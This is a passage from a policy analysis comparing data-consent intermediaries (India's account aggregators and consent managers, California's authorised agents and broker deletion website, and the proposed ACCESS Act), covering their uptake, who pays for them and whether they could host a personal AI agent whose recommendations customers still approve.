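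A single consent can also cover repeated access over time. Institutions have used the system to fetch data more than six billion times, or about 12 times for each fulfilled consent. A customer who approves repeated access for a year doesn't have to decide again each month. This is a narrow form of pre-consent, with a named recipient, a stated purpose and an expiry date, and it seems to work at a large scale.

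Sahamati is an industry body that the Reserve Bank recognised as the sector's self-regulator in June 2026. The finance ministry also takes its usage figures from Sahamati, so they are not an independent check. The totals are still useful for judging scale, but Sahamati's claim that aggregators "enabled" the loans is more doubtful, because many of the borrowers could have sent their bank statements another way.

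### India's consent managers

India now wants to extend the idea beyond finance. Its Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 created the consent manager, a company that lets people give, review and withdraw consent to many organisations in one place. ELP's *Consent Manager under the DPDP Act* (2026) explains that consent managers must act on the person's behalf and are accountable to them. Like account aggregators, they should be "data blind", meaning they handle the consent without seeing the data.

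Nobody can judge yet how well this works, because the registration rule took effect only on 13 November 2026 (Verma, *DPDP Dilemma*, 2026). IANS's *Personal data protection* (2026) reports that the government opened an online portal for applications and a company needs a net worth of at least 20 million rupees, roughly $200,000.

The Data Protection Board, which is supposed to assess the applications, had no members when the portal opened. The government had begun recruiting a chairperson and four members in May, but an official told the Hindustan Times that it had not finalised the appointments by 14 November. Companies still have some time to prepare, since the Act's wider duties and penalties don't start until 13 May 2027, according to *India opens consent manager registration with a ₹2 crore net worth floor* (Rijo, 2026).

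Consent managers may find it harder to attract companies than account aggregators did. Tsaaro's *Consent Manager Registration Opens* points out that the rules don't require organisations to use one, so a shop can keep asking for consent on its own website. Lenders join the account aggregator network to get bank records, but the main effect of joining a consent manager is that a shop's customers can withdraw their consent more easily.

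### Authorised agents in California

Under the California Consumer Privacy Act, people can appoint an authorised agent, which may be a company, to ask a business to show them their data, delete it or stop selling it. To stop a sale, the agent needs only the person's signed permission. For requests to see or delete data, the business may also ask the person to prove their identity or confirm that they appointed the agent. The agent may not use the data it receives for its own purposes.

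In 2020, Consumer Reports asked 543 Californians to opt out by themselves at 214 data brokers, companies that trade in personal data. On 42.5% of the brokers' websites, at least one of three testers could not find the opt-out link required by law. Consumer Reports then acted as the agent for more than a hundred volunteers and sent opt-out requests to about 20 companies. Some complied, but others ignored the requests or made the volunteers do more work. The law was in its first year, and companies may have improved since.

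In 2024 Consumer Reports tested seven paid services that ask people-search sites to remove their customers' addresses and phone numbers. It found 332 listings for its 32 volunteers across 13 sites, and only 35% were gone after four months. People who sent the requests by hand got 70% removed. The best two services removed 68% and 65%, although one cost $249 a year and the other $20. The worst two removed 6%. Only a few volunteers tried each service, so the ranking is rough, but the gap between 68% and 6% is too wide to blame on uncooperative websites alone. Customers would have had trouble telling which services worked without searching each site again.

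In January 2026 California opened its own intermediary, a state website where residents can make a single deletion request that goes to every registered data broker. The law required brokers to start processing the requests in August and to check for new ones at least every 45 days. The website makes no judgements, but it removes two of the obstacles that Consumer Reports found, because residents don't have to search for a link and brokers can't claim that they don't deal with agents.

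### The ACCESS Act's right to delegate

Under California's privacy law, agents can exercise only the rights in that law and can't insist on using someone's account. Senators Mark Warner, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a broader bill, the ACCESS Act, in 2019. It would have required platforms with more than 100 million monthly users in the United States to let a user's chosen agent manage that user's content, settings and interactions.

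The agent would have had to register with the Federal Trade Commission, protect the user's data, and avoid benefiting itself at the user's expense. Warner's 2026 draft law on AI agents sets similar conditions. Of all the legal roles described here, the earlier agent's role came closest to the World Economic Forum task force's "right to delegate", because the agent could have made choices within the user's instructions instead of only passing on requests.

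The senators reintroduced the bill in 2022, but Congress never passed it. It mainly targeted social networks, so it might not have settled Amazon's dispute with Perplexity. But it would have tested whether a platform can safely give a third party the same control over an account that the user has. Courts are now deciding that question without a statute written for it.

### Who pays

Account aggregators are paid mainly by the lenders and other institutions that receive the data, and most customers pay nothing. The Reserve Bank requires each aggregator to publish a pricing policy but doesn't set the price. Singh (2023), in *How Price Wars Hurt Account Aggregators*, called the business model "broken". Two of India's largest conglomerates, Reliance Industries and Aditya Birla Group, had given up newly approved licences in 2019 or 2020, possibly because they saw no solid business case. The number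 of consents has grown enormously since Singh's article, but this doesn't show that the aggregators are profitable.

This arrangement would break the task force's neutrality rule for Valexander. The conflict is fairly mild for an account aggregator, which gains when a customer consents and might design its screens to encourage that, but can't consent for them. If an aggregator began answering requests itself, it could earn a fee only by approving them. India's way of paying intermediaries is therefore a poor model for an agent that decides on a person's behalf.

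In 2014 Datacoup, an American personal data store, offered people about $8 a month for access to records such as their card purchases and social media activity, which it hoped to combine and sell to companies. It closed in 2019. One failed start-up proves little, but $8 a month is not much for a record of someone's card purchases. European law now bars registered intermediaries from selling the data they handle.

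Subscriptions avoid both problems, as the Californian removal services show, but people have to pay for privacy, and may pay for a service that hardly works. Consumer Reports offers its agent, Permission Slip, for free and can support it with memberships and grants. California funds its deletion website with fees that the law imposes on data brokers. This seems the cleanest arrangement because the brokers can't reward the state for approving more of their uses, but it requires a law and a public body to run it.

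### What explains the differences

| Intermediary | Who decides | Must companies deal with it? | Main income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered EU service | The person, with advice | No general duty | Fees; no profit from the data |
| Indian account aggregator | The person, for each consent | Yes, institutions that hold data and have joined | Institutions that receive data |
| Indian consent manager | The person | No, they can ask for consent directly | Not yet clear |
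| Californian authorised agent | The person, often for many companies at once | Yes, for rights in the privacy law | Subscriptions or a non-profit |
| California's deletion website | The person, once for all brokers | Yes, all registered brokers | Fees from brokers |

The duty to deal with an intermediary probably explains part of India's lead over Europe. An Indian bank in the network must send the records when it receives a valid consent. The Reserve Bank also requires any institution it regulates to supply its own data if it wants data from others. In Europe, an intermediary usually has to persuade each company separately to share data. The Data Act now requires makers of connected products, such as cars, to share data with a third party the user chooses, but that covers only a small part of what a personal agent handles.

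A legal duty isn't enough by itself, though, since Californian businesses also had one and Consumer Reports still had trouble. The difference is that an account aggregator brings a lender information that helps it make a loan, whereas an authorised agent mostly tells a company to stop doing something profitable. India's 500 million consents are therefore strong evidence that an intermediary can deliver a person's consent, but hardly any evidence that it can get a company to comply with a refusal, which is what the traveller needs when the booking service wants to sell the record to advertisers.

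The other causes are harder to separate. India's network has a powerful regulator, a single industry, common technical standards and customers who want a loan, and any of these might matter more than the duty to share. Europe's Act covers every industry and is much newer. Consent managers will be a useful comparison because they operate in the same country with a similar design, but without the lenders' demand for data. If they spread as quickly as account aggregators, the demand for loans was less important than it looks.

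Almost none of these intermediaries makes decisions for its customers, so the record can't show whether people would be better off if one did. Customers may prefer to decide for themselves, or the law may require intermediaries to leave the decisions to them. The absence of scandals over wrong guesses isn't evidence in favour of agents either, because an aggregator that passes on a customer's own answer doesn't have to guess.

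India's account aggregator network would be a good place to test a personal AI agent. The agent could read a lender's request, compare it with the customer's rules and recommend an answer. The aggregator would pass on the answer without seeing the customer's records. The Reserve Bank requires the customer's explicit consent, so the customer would still have to approve each answer at first. Since the aggregator logs every consent, researchers could measure how often customers overruled the agent, and whether those who never did were reading its recommendations.
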